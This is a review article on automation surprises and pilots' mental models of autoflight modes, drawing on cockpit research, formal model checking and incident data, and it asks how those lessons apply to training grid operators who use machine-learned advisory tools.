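# Automation surprise and mental-model training, from airliner cockpits to learned tools in grid control rooms

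## What an automation surprise is and what grid operators are being given

An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expected. The term comes from aviation. In a typical case, an airliner stays level past the point where its crew expected it to start descending, even though every part of the aircraft is working as designed. The surprise arises because the crew's understanding of the system's rules doesn't match the rules themselves. Researchers have studied this mismatch since the 1980s, partly in the hope that better training would reduce it. A related problem arises in electricity grid control rooms when the software advising the operator is machine-learned, because even its developers cannot give the operator a full set of rules to learn.

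### Origins of the term

Wiener and Curry (1980) described the problem in *Flight-Deck Automation* before it had a name. Earl Wiener studied human factors, or how people use equipment, at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry was at NASA's Ames Research Center. Microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many tasks that crews did by hand, and the two asked which of those tasks should be automated. In one of their examples from a cockpit newsletter, an aircraft levelled off with its throttles at idle and slowed almost to a stall before the crew added power. Wiener and Curry wondered in passing whether the autothrottle, which sets engine power, had been on, or whether the crew had only expected it to be. The newsletter's reports were too brief for them to divide the blame among the hardware, the way the crew had set it up, and "inappropriate expectations of how the equipment should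 operate".

The word "surprise" came in through a questionnaire. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, an early airliner with computer screens in place of many of the old dials. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft and had mixed feelings about what its automation did to their workload and their errors. Among the statements Wiener asked them to rate was one saying that things still happened in the 757's automation that surprised them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, followed this up by asking pilots of another Boeing, the 737-300, to describe the surprises in detail. They also passed on Wiener's summary of what pilots in such cockpits most often ask: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will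 it do next? To these they added a fourth question, which became the title of a paper, Sarter and Woods's *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

The full phrase became the title of a chapter in the *Handbook of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, *Automation surprises* by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997). Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, cited that chapter for the idea. They counted it as a surprise when an autoflight system did something the crew did not expect or failed to do something the crew expected. They found that crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's movement and seldom from the displays, which can leave little time to recover. They judged the risk greatest when the automation acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and the displays give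 weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, lists undetected sensor failures and uninformative displays as causes of surprise, alongside mistaken ideas of how the system works. Training about the system's logic, meaning the rules or computation by which it turns inputs into outputs, mainly addresses the mistaken ideas. The problem has persisted even as automation has become familiar. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still called such surprises a significant safety concern.

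### What an autoflight system does

An airliner's autoflight system consists of an autopilot that steers, an autothrottle that sets engine power, and a flight management computer that works out the path for both to follow. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots fly with this system by giving it targets. A pilot can dial a speed, heading, altitude or vertical speed into a panel of knobs and buttons, or type a whole sequence of targets into the flight management computer before the flight.

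A target has no effect until the pilot activates a mode that uses it. A mode is a setting in which an automated system follows one set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares this to a universal remote control in which someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the remote is in television mode, so the television turns off. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots use one display window to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. Descents of 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same in that window. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, a quarter of the other rate.

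The pilot chooses a mode by pressing a button, but the computer may later change it. Some changes happen when the aircraft reaches a target, as when it levels off at the altitude the pilot set. Others protect the aircraft. Suppose a pilot flying the 737-300 in vertical speed mode asks for a steeper climb than the engines can sustain. The autopilot raises the nose to hold the climb rate, and the airspeed falls. When the airspeed gets too far from its target, the system switches to level change mode, in which the autopilot uses the nose to hold airspeed and the climb rate becomes whatever the engines can supply. The climb rate can therefore change sharply without any action by the pilot, and pilots told Sarter and Woods that such changes surprised them.

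A cockpit display called the flight mode annunciator shows the active modes as short abbreviations, along with the armed modes, which take over once some condition is met. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Boeing researchers cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in a flight-safety magazine. The display shows the modes' names but not their rules, which pilots have to remember.

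Those rules can be hard to guess. Vertical navigation is the autoflight function that chooses climb, descent and speed targets to follow a planned vertical path. Even if a pilot has programmed a descent correctly and activated vertical navigation, the aircraft will not leave its cruise altitude unless the pilot has also dialled a lower altitude into the panel. Designers added this restriction as a protection. Sarter and Woods report that a pilot who forgets it sees the aircraft fly level past the planned descent point while its airspeed drops.

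The definition of mode confusion that Rosenkrans quotes covers two kinds of mistake. A crew may believe the system is in one mode when it is in another, as when a pilot enters an angle and gets a vertical speed. Or the crew may identify the mode correctly but misunderstand what it does, as with the aircraft that would not descend. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief, and it can last a whole flight without consequence. If an event exposes the mistake, that event is an automation surprise.

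### Mental models and two kinds of knowledge

A mental model is a person's working understanding of a system, used to explain what the system does and predict what it will do next. Writers have differed over what that understanding contains, and Rouse and Morris's *On Looking into the Black Box* reviews how various fields use the term. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) uses it to mean knowledge of how a device works inside. Field researchers have tended to define it more broadly. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a study of eight petrochemical panel operators, who run a plant from a control room much as grid operators run a network. The researchers began with the definition "someone's understanding of how something works" but dropped it as too narrow, because the operators' understanding also included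 how the system fails and how to work around it.

Most of these accounts mix structural knowledge, which is knowing how a system works inside, with behavioural knowledge, which is knowing what it does in which conditions without knowing how. The difference matters a good deal when the system is machine-learned. A pilot who has learned that the aircraft will not start down until they dial in a lower altitude has behavioural knowledge of vertical navigation. A pilot who knows that the computer treats the altitude on the panel as a limit on every programmed climb and descent has some structural knowledge, and can work out that a climb will stop there too, even if no instructor mentioned climbs.

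Behavioural knowledge is quicker to teach, and it may be all a pilot needs for routine flying. But it covers only the conditions somebody has observed or thought to list. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean applying training to situations it did not include. The usual argument for structural knowledge is that it should transfer better, though this has to be tested.

The line between the two is not sharp. Mauro and colleagues hold that pilots can do without "the intricacies of the underlying engineering" but must know, for each mode, what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it will do on reaching or missing them. Most of this is knowledge of behaviour, but some of it, such as what data a mode uses, is also knowledge of how the system is put together. An instructor can list both kinds because engineers wrote the rules of each mode and somebody can look them up.

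### The grid control room

A system operator is the certified person who runs the transmission grid, the high-voltage network, in real time from a control room. The operator watches power flows, voltages and frequency, approves equipment outages, and tries to ensure the grid could lose any one major line or generator and keep running. In North America, the reliability standard PER-005 governs operators' training.

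An overloaded line is a common threat to that condition. Current heats the conductor and makes it sag, and a sagging line can touch a tree and trip out of service. Its power then shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, which may overload too. The operator can relieve the line by redispatch, which means telling some generators to produce less and others, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. The other main remedy is switching, in which the operator opens or closes circuit breakers to change the network's layout and send power along different paths. Switching often costs less, but its effects can be harder to foresee because one breaker may alter flows over a wide area.

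Operators already rely on many programs. The simplest follow written rules, such as sounding an alarm when a line passes a set percentage of its rating. Others use physics. The state estimator computes the grid's most likely present condition from imperfect measurements. It finds the set of voltages across the network that, by the laws of electric circuits, would produce flows closest to the meter readings. If it has the wrong status for a breaker, it may surprise operators with a distorted picture or no solution. But an engineer can trace the bad result to the wrong status and teach operators to recognize that kind of failure.

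A learned tool is decision-support software whose outputs come from a model fitted to data rather than from rules written by engineers. The state estimator also fits something to data, but it fits only the condition of the grid at one moment, using equations that engineers took from physics and that stay the same from run to run. In a learned tool, the fitting produces the relation between input and output itself. In a neural network, a common kind of learned model, that relation consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which multiply and combine the inputs layer by layer. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs score well on many examples, without anyone deciding what a particular weight should mean.

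### A hypothetical advisory

Suppose a control room has a learned advisory, a large neural network that recommends one switching or redispatch action whenever a line is overloaded. Its developers trained it on millions of simulated grid conditions, scoring it higher when its action brought every line back within limits at low cost. It receives the state estimator's output every few minutes. It cannot operate equipment, so the operator sees its recommendation and a forecast of the line's loading, then decides what to do.

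For several months the advisory has responded to overloads on one line by recommending redispatch between the same two power stations. One afternoon the line reaches 108 per cent of its rating, in conditions that look to the operator like those of the earlier overloads, and the advisory recommends opening a breaker at a substation 80 kilometres away. This is an automation surprise, and Wiener's questions fit it well enough. The screen shows what the advisory is doing. The operator can also check the proposal with a conventional power-flow program, which calculates from circuit laws what would happen if the breaker opened. The program might confirm that the loading would fall to 94 per cent. This tests whether the action would work, but it does not explain why the recommendation changed today or show what the advisory will recommend in an hour, when the evening load arrives.

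The operator might take those questions to the vendor, and the vendor could not fully answer them either. The sense of "fully" is narrow. The vendor has the weights and knows the training procedure, and for any single grid condition can run the network and reproduce its output exactly. What nobody has is a statement of rules, in terms that a person could learn and apply, that predicts the output for every condition the advisory might meet. Developers can offer partial regularities, for instance that the advisory mostly prefers redispatch when spare generation is cheap. These are pieces of behavioural knowledge, and they come with exceptions that nobody has listed. Developers can also supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards, perhaps by highlighting the measurements that seemed to influence it most. Such an account may not match the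 network's actual computation. (Some learned models, such as a decision tree with a handful of branches, are small enough to read in full, and for those the difficulty mostly disappears.)

The contrast with the cockpit has limits, because people can write rules without foreseeing much of what those rules will do. Rosenkrans describes how a team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins applied mathematical search methods to a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system, and found hidden modes and pilot inputs that had no effect. Still, the team was searching a written specification, and an instructor could then explain and teach each thing it found. The advisory's weights are just as available for inspection, but an instructor cannot simply read comparable lessons from them.

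### The question and the evidence

Aviation's remedy was to give operators a more accurate mental model of the automation. It is unclear whether that would work in a grid control room when the tool is learned and part of what an instructor would want to teach does not exist in teachable form. In early work on cockpit automation, Wiener and Curry invited readers to apply much of what they wrote to nuclear power generation, and Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, thought that the cockpit findings "probably apply equally to other industries". They were thinking of automation that engineers had specified.

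The evidence on this question varies in strength. Theories of how surprises arise suggest what an operator would need to know to avoid one. Accident and incident reports establish that surprises happen and can kill, but they are a poor guide to how often surprises occur. Surveys and interviews record what working pilots remember and are willing to report, while simulator tests reveal gaps in knowledge that pilots may not know they have. Only training experiments can show whether teaching the automation's logic changes what people do afterwards, and aviation automation had logic that could be taught. For learned tools, the nearest equivalent is experiments in which people try to predict a model's output, mostly in settings unlike a control room. The grid industry's training documents show what operators currently learn about their software.

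## Theories of how a surprise arises

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, point out that a pilot's expectation can fail because the mental model is wrong or because the pilot applies a correct model to wrong information. Computer scientists have concentrated on wrong models, because they can write a model down and check it against the machine. Psychologists have asked how pilots come to hold wrong models, and whether trust and attention matter more than knowledge. These accounts imply different goals for training.

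### An altitude capture that cancelled itself

Several theorists have examined the same incident, which the NASA researcher Everett Palmer reported in 1995. It comes from a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) retells it in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when they were cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled 5,000 into the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the selected altitude. He chose vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for airspeed mode, in which the autopilot varies the climb rate to keep the airspeed constant. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically switched to ALT CAP,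 a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel up to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot returned to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

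Altitude capture had in fact armed, but the autopilot disarms it on entering level-off mode. If the pilot then selects another climbing mode, nothing remains to end the climb. The only sign in the cockpit was that the flight mode annunciator window that had read ALT went blank. Nobody could have read that change in a tenth of a second, but the captain had about 15 seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. His remark suggests that he never connected the missing capture with his turn of the wheel.

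### Running the machine against the pilot's model

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wrote both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines. A state machine is a set of states together with a rule that gives the next state for each possible event. Call the autopilot's rule δ and the rule in the pilot's head δ′. If the autopilot is in state *s* while the pilot's model is in state *s*′, then an event *e* moves the pair to

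(δ(*s*, *e*), δ′(*s*′, *e*)).

A program called a model checker begins with the starting pair and applies every event to every pair it reaches until it finds no new pairs, which must happen eventually if the number of states is finite. At each pair, the program tests whether the two descriptions still agree on whatever the analyst cares about. If they don't, it prints the sequence of events that led there, which is a potential automation surprise.

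Rushby gave the autopilot two variables. One is its mode, which can be vertical speed, airspeed, level-off or altitude hold, and the other is whether capture is armed. He gave the pilot a simpler picture. The mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once the pilot has armed capture, it stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms it. The two descriptions agree when

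pilot expects a stop = (capture armed OR mode is level-off).

The table follows Palmer's case in this simplified form, with an extra turn of the wheel at step 2 for contrast.

| Step | Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the climb stop? | Pilot expects a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Climb begins | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| 1 | Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
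| 2 | Pilot turns vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Aircraft nears the altitude | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Pilot turns vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The wheel changes only the rate of climb at step 2, but the same movement cancels the stop at step 4, and the pilot's model has no transition for that. Rushby's program, Murφ, found the disagreement in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time.

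The pilot's model also leaves out the level-off mode, but that omission does no harm by itself. At step 3 the autopilot has changed mode and disarmed capture while the pilot's model has not changed, yet both still lead to a level-off at 5,000 feet. In this account, then, an accurate mental model can omit much of the machine, as long as no sequence of events makes the omission matter. Training therefore has a smaller and more exact target than full structural knowledge. An instructor could correct this model by teaching one behavioural rule, that selecting a climbing mode after the level-off has begun cancels the capture, although a pilot can use the rule only after noticing that the level-off has begun.

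The alternative is to repair the autopilot, which took three changes. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw by searching a formal specification by hand for mode changes that happen without pilot input. They proposed leaving capture armed until the autopilot reaches altitude hold. Rushby put that repair into his version, and Murφ found a new surprise. If the pilot armed capture and then pressed altitude hold partway up, the repaired autopilot would disarm capture, while the pilot's model still had it armed. Rushby changed altitude hold so that it only suspended the capture, and Murφ found another surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel after the level-off had begun, capture would disarm but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore that press. Murφ then tried all six events in every reachable state, except for the one press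 that the new rule blocks, and found seven states and no disagreement between the autopilot and the pilot's model.

Rushby suggested using the method in training as well as in design. An analyst could write an instruction manual as a state machine and compare it with the aircraft, or compare a mental model of the Airbus A320 with the A340. Any disagreements in the second comparison would show what pilots converting from one to the other need to learn. He reported no trial of either proposal. Another group also applied model checking to Palmer's case, in *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001), to show that the technique could catch such a problem early in design.

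### Correct models that still fail

A pilot with a perfect mental model of an automated system can still be surprised by it. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) shows this with a car's cruise control. On a rainy night, in slow highway traffic, Asaf Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator to drive at about 60. Some ten miles later he took an exit and lifted his foot to slow down for a curve into a busy intersection. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control, which he had forgotten, took over again and drove the car into the intersection, where there were no other cars at the time.

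Degani may have known how cruise control works, but he couldn't see which state it was in. The switches look the same whether the system is only on or is waiting to resume a stored speed, and this car had no indicator light. Andre and Degani argue that to predict what a machine will do, an operator needs a complete model of its states and transitions, the ability to sense the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to track the current state. They add that the display should show the current state so that the operator needn't remember it. By that standard, even a driver who fully understood cruise control could not have predicted what this car would do when he lifted his foot.

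Degani and Michael Heymann developed this into a formal procedure. The analyst writes down how the machine behaves, the tasks the user must do, what the display shows, and what the user has learned about the machine, then checks whether the display and that knowledge are enough for the user to do every task reliably. Rushby says they described an autopilot, then in service, whose pilots could not accurately predict the results of certain actions.

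His own version of the problem modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could flip the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. Disagreements appeared throughout the search. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and a pilot who checked it before every action. After that, no pilot action led to a disagreement. The pilot's knowledge of the logic was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from the light and the habit of checking it. Trippe and Mauro make a similar point about training. They argue that knowing the modes provides a framework, but pilots also have to know where to find current information about the aircraft, look there, and read it correctly.

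### Why pilots' models shrink

Rushby postulated a faulty model and didn't try to explain how a pilot would come to have one. Denis Javaux, a work psychologist at the University of Liège, took up that question in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), starting from rules on the Boeing 737 that change with the context.

To hold altitude, the pilot normally presses the altitude hold switch and the aircraft stays level. Once the autopilot has locked on to the radio beams that guide a landing, pressing the switch does nothing. The pilot must disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors (the displays that show the pilot how to steer), re-engage the autopilot, and only then press the switch. Abandoning a take-off has a similar exception. Above 64 knots, the pilot pulls the thrust levers back to idle and the autothrottle disengages. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is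 still driving the engines towards take-off power, so the levers move forward again if the pilot pulls them back and lets go without first disengaging it.

The display has exceptions too. When vertical navigation levels the aircraft at an intermediate altitude the pilot has selected, the annunciator shows ALT HOLD in the vertical mode field, although vertical navigation is still engaged. The pilot can tell that it is still engaged only from the thrust mode shown beside ALT HOLD.

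Each exception gives the pilot another condition to test and another sequence to remember. Javaux measures this burden as cognitive complexity, the mental resources a person needs to perform a task to a given standard. Everyday flying gives pilots little practice with these exceptions. Javaux's *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002) attributes the form of a user's knowledge to implicit learning, which is learning from experience without intending to. In Rushby's description of the idea, which Javaux developed with Peter Polson, people unconsciously simplify their mental models by dropping the parts they rarely use. A pilot may forget an uncommon transition or merge it with a similar, common one. For example, the rule "press the switch to hold altitude, except on an approach" can become "press the switch to hold altitude".

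The shorter rule is correct on most occasions when a pilot wants to hold altitude, so experience rarely corrects it. Palmer's case would fit, although this is an inference and he did not test it. Pilots often adjust their vertical speed during climbs, but presumably seldom in the few seconds after a level-off begins.

If Javaux is right, ordinary flying will wear down what pilots learn in their initial course, however good it is. They would need to practise the rare transitions repeatedly, or designers would have to remove the exceptions. Training can even strengthen the wrong rule. Javaux notes that pilots usually practise abandoned take-offs close to the highest speed at which they can still stop, where pulling the levers back is all they need to do with the thrust. Rushby proposed taking the model in a training manual, simplifying it as Javaux and Polson describe, and checking the result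 against the machine. Refresher training could then cover any mismatches.

Javaux reports that his predictions agree strongly with what observers have seen in operation. However, he built the account to explain published findings about the same family of aircraft, so a correct prediction about an aircraft not yet studied would be stronger evidence.

### Complexity that an operator can hold

Sanjay Vakil and John Hansman of MIT doubted that anyone had ever given pilots a coherent model of the automation. For *Applying a Common Conceptual Model Approach to Vertical Navigation Automation* (1998), they reviewed training literature, interviewed airline pilots and check pilots, and contacted avionics manufacturers, covering seven aircraft types from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. They found no simple, consistent overall model for any of these aircraft. The training material consisted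 of operating rules, with little about causes or how the system fitted together. Pilots therefore built their own models, mostly from normal flights, and these might fail in an emergency, when a pilot most needs to intervene.

They concluded that, since the pilot has final authority and must be able to take over, automation should perhaps be no more complex than a model that an operator can remember and readily use. Designers would write that model before building the system, and it would then serve as the functional specification, the basis for certification and the source of the training material. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers finish a system and instructors then look for a way to explain it.

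The proposal needs a measure of complexity. Vakil and Hansman discuss counting the separate conditions that decide whether a mode change occurs, and they compare that count with the five to nine items that people can hold in short-term memory. In their example, a switch into vertical speed mode can happen in three ways, each involving no more than two conditions, which seems manageable. The transition that surprised Palmer's captain also depends on only two conditions, the autopilot levelling off and the pilot moving the wheel. But the count doesn't measure how rarely pilots encounter a transition, and on Javaux's account that rarity makes the transition easy to forget.

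Vakil and Hansman sketched a vertical navigation system without modes, in which pitch always controls the path and thrust always controls the speed. A pilot could predict it easily, but it would do less and would leave the pilot to keep the aircraft within its limits. They also rated changes to procedures as cheap, changes to training as slightly more expensive, better displays as expensive, and new automation as very expensive. These differences may explain why airlines so often turn to training, whether or not it is the best remedy.

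### Too much trust, or the wrong frame

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave more weight to attention than to knowledge. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) contrasts their model with one by Rankin, Woltjer and Field. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, automation that works well leads people to trust it too much and monitor it too little, so they lose track of what is happening. This complacency can grow as long as nothing contradicts it. The model assumes an ideal allocation of attention, against which an observer can judge what the operator did.

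Rankin, Woltjer and Field drop that standard and describe surprise in terms of sensemaking, the continuous work of fitting what one observes to what one expects. A crew interprets the aircraft's behavior through a frame, their current understanding of the situation. They may pass over signs that don't fit the frame until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. They are surprised when they recognize the mismatch, and they respond by finding a new frame.

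The two models predict different effects of a surprise on trust. In Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model, even a single contradiction can reduce trust considerably. In Rankin and colleagues' sensemaking model, a crew may revise their understanding of the situation and trust the automation as much as before. *Models of Automation Surprise* infers that, under the complacency model, a warning system or the other pilot will often have to point out the problem, whereas under the sensemaking model the surprised pilot can notice it unaided. The complacency model attributes the surprise to excessive trust and poor awareness of the situation, and the sensemaking model attributes it mainly to not knowing enough about how the automation behaves in the circumstances. The paper tested these predictions in a survey of airline pilots and concluded that the answers favoured the sensemaking model.

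The prediction about detection is the least secure of these. It is the survey paper's own inference from Parasuraman and Manzey's model, and a complacent pilot could surely look up late and notice the problem without help. It can also be hard to tell from a single case which model applies, as Palmer's captain shows. He might have missed the blank window because he trusted the capture and had stopped checking it. Or he might have seen what he expected until the altimeter passed 5,000 feet, then adopted a new frame, "it didn't arm", which was wrong but still led him to press the right button.

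The complacency model implies that training should work on monitoring, so that people keep checking automation that has never failed. Rankin and colleagues recommend scenarios with ambiguous and conflicting information, to prepare crews for surprises that instructors cannot list in advance. Lessons on the automation's logic fit the sensemaking model more clearly, because it treats missing knowledge as the main cause of surprise, but even there they are only part of the preparation.

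### What a formal check can prove

Of these approaches, only the state-machine method can provide proofs. It requires a written description of the automation's transitions, and nobody has produced one for a learned tool in terms a person could follow. The number of states must also be small enough to search. Rushby reports that programs like Murφ routinely handle tens of millions of states, but a continuous quantity such as altitude would produce far too many, so the analyst has to reduce it to a few categories, such as near the target altitude or at it.

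A search that finds no disagreement proves that no sequence of the listed events, however long or unlikely, will make the description of the pilot's mental model disagree with the description of the machine. Simulator sessions with test pilots can't establish this because they cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby's version also allowed physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before approaching it. These don't undermine a finding of no disagreement, because the search still covers every real sequence. If the search does find a disagreement, someone has to check that the events could really happen in that order.

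The proof applies to the aircraft only if the description matches it. Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his description was accurate for the real DC-9 or MD-88. He described the purpose of the method as "refutation rather than verification", meaning that it searches for possible surprises but does not guarantee that none exist. A disagreement also does not show that any pilot holds the postulated model, or how often the surprise would occur. Rushby acknowledged that the method leaves out a pilot's difficulty in recalling the right model and the competing demands on attention.

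His state machines also have no clock, so they do not distinguish a gap of a tenth of a second between two events from a gap of ten minutes. For Palmer's captain, the length of that gap determined whether he could have read the display before he touched the wheel. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) partly addressed this by combining the exhaustive search with a simulation that includes time.

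Finding an adequate mental model is a different problem from teaching it. In *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis start from a "full-control mental model", a formal abstraction containing everything a perfect operator would need to control a system completely without surprises. They point out that the concept doesn't show how a real operator could reach that level, and they separately consider how to divide the teaching into parts.

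## Accident and incident reports

Incident reports can show that pilots have encountered a surprising sequence of events, whereas a model checker can only find sequences that would surprise them. Pilots in the United States may report their own mishaps to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database, in return for a degree of amnesty.

Rosenkrans gives some examples from 2007. The captain of a DC-9 wrote that his first officer had cleaned the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. The air was bumpy, and neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded 250 feet above the altitude they had been holding. On a 737-700, after the aircraft hit another's wake, the roll mode changed from heading select to control wheel steering, which leaves the bank angle to the pilot. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft strayed about 70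 degrees off course. Both crews may have known the rules of every mode involved, but they didn't know that the mode had changed.

### Counting the reports

Researchers at MIT searched the database's reports from 1990 to 1994, using words such as "mode", "capture" and "flight management system". The search returned 300 reports, and the team classed 184 of them as mode awareness problems (Vakil, 1996, *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*). The team used that label for roughly what others call automation surprises, so it covers more than mode confusion and includes equipment failures. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) lists the causes the team assigned.

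| Cause | Share of the 184 reports |
|---|---|
| Mistake in entering the flight plan | 46% |
| Failure, such as a database error or faulty hardware | 34% |
| Mode change that the crew missed or did not anticipate | 20% |
| Insufficient knowledge of the avionics | 18% |
| Poor coordination between the pilots | 14% |

The shares add up to 132 per cent because about 30 per cent of the reports fell into more than one category.

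Lessons on the automation's logic would most directly address insufficient knowledge, which accounts for only about 33 reports in five years. The true number could be larger, because a pilot may miss a mode change that no instructor ever said could happen at that point, and an analyst working from the pilot's short account can't easily tell this from inattention. The largest category may be inflated. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, point out that a single typing error can prompt a pilot to file a report. They add that this may itself be a concern if automation lets such a small error have serious consequences.

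Most of the reports concerned height and speed rather than heading. Vakil puts the share at 62.7 per cent, while Aviation Week's *Incidents Reveal Mode Confusion* gives 74 per cent for what appear to be the same 184 incidents. The magazine classed every incident as either vertical or horizontal, whereas Vakil had another category for reports that involved both. The two figures would agree if the magazine had left out reports involving both and these made up about 15 per cent of the total.

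The imbalance has a good engineering explanation. An autopilot controls heading only by rolling the aircraft, but it can use either pitch or thrust to control height and speed, depending on the mode. However, reporting bias may inflate the figure. Air traffic control radar measures altitude more precisely than position, so controllers are more likely to catch a pilot who strays vertically, and that pilot has more to gain from the amnesty for reporting.

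The total of 184 also does not give a rate. Feary and colleagues cite an estimate that the database received about 8,000 reports of altitude deviations a year, and a keyword search would have missed any surprise described in other words.

### The working group's figures

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots, reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, 734 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and data from observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. Later researchers cite the group for the finding that inadequate knowledge of autoflight systems contributed to over 40 per cent of the accidents and 30 per cent of the major incidents.

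Those percentages represent small numbers, at least 11 accidents and about six incidents. The accidents happened after an earlier study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (1996), and investigators had finished their reports on them by July 2009. Some writers date the percentages to 2001 to 2007, but those years apply to the pilots' own reports. The group took its causes from the investigators' reports and did not re-examine the evidence. It warned that investigators usually cannot determine with much confidence what a crew intended or how they used the automation.

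The difference between the 40 per cent and the MIT team's 18 per cent could just as easily come from the sources as from ignorance turning incidents into accidents. Accident investigators can go through manuals and training records, where they have a good chance of finding some gap. A pilot filing a voluntary report may be unaware of the gap or prefer not to mention it.

Neither figure shows how much a knowledge gap raises the risk of an accident, because that depends on how common such gaps are when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 11 of the 26 accident crews had a gap, which is odds of 11 to 15. If one ordinary crew in ten has a comparable gap, the odds on ordinary flights are 1 to 9, and

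(11/15) ÷ (1/9) = 6.6,

so the odds of an accident are 6.6 times as high for crews with the gap. But if 11 ordinary crews in 26 have one too, the ratio is 1, and the gap tells us nothing about who will crash. Surveys suggest that such gaps are common, so the lower ratio isn't fanciful. The observed flights come closest to supplying the missing comparison. Even there, an observer mainly sees what a crew does, and a gap in knowledge may not show on a day when nothing calls for that knowledge.

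The working group's interviews with eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation suggest how gaps arise. It heard that pilots learned which steps to take but not how the systems worked, that training seldom included subtle or partial failures, and that manufacturers did not always explain the systems' logic. Some training centres had written their own manuals and failed to update them as the aircraft changed. More training hours may not be enough to fix this. One operator was frustrated that its pilots still had trouble understanding some systems after training for far longer than the minimum.

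### Strasbourg: the wrong mode

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into high ground, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The published approach came down in steps, which Vakil says many pilots replaced with a single descent at 3.3 degrees. The crew presumably wanted that angle. But the A320 displayed angles and vertical speeds in the same window, and with the autopilot in vertical speed mode, nearly the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, the rate at which Vakil says the aircraft was descending. He calls this twice the intended rate, though at a plausible approach speed of 140 knots it would be about four times. Only a decimal point in the window and the text on the flight mode annunciator distinguished the two settings.

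The crew could have understood both modes perfectly and still made this mistake by believing they were in the other one. The mistake also doesn't seem unique to them. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) triggered the wrong mode in a simulator, and 10 of 12 airline pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before a significant deviation.

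Still, nobody can be sure what the crew believed, because neither pilot survived. The investigators, quoted by Rosenkrans, stated that the crew had given an unintentional command because they believed the autopilot was in a different mode, but Vakil treats the mistaken mode as speculation. Hindsight also makes the decimal point look like a more obvious clue than it was. The crew had a whole panel of instruments to watch and no reason to single out the one that showed it.

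### Modes that stop guarding the speed

In some modes the automation protects the aircraft's speed, and in others it leaves that to the pilot. In 1979 a DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg, probably after its automation changed from the first kind of mode to the second without the crew noticing. US investigators, whom Rosenkrans quotes, thought the captain might have pulled a knob while using it to set a speed of 320 knots. That would have changed the autothrottle's mode and switched the autopilot from holding airspeed to holding vertical speed. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain a climb that the engines could not sustain at that height. The crew recovered from the stall.

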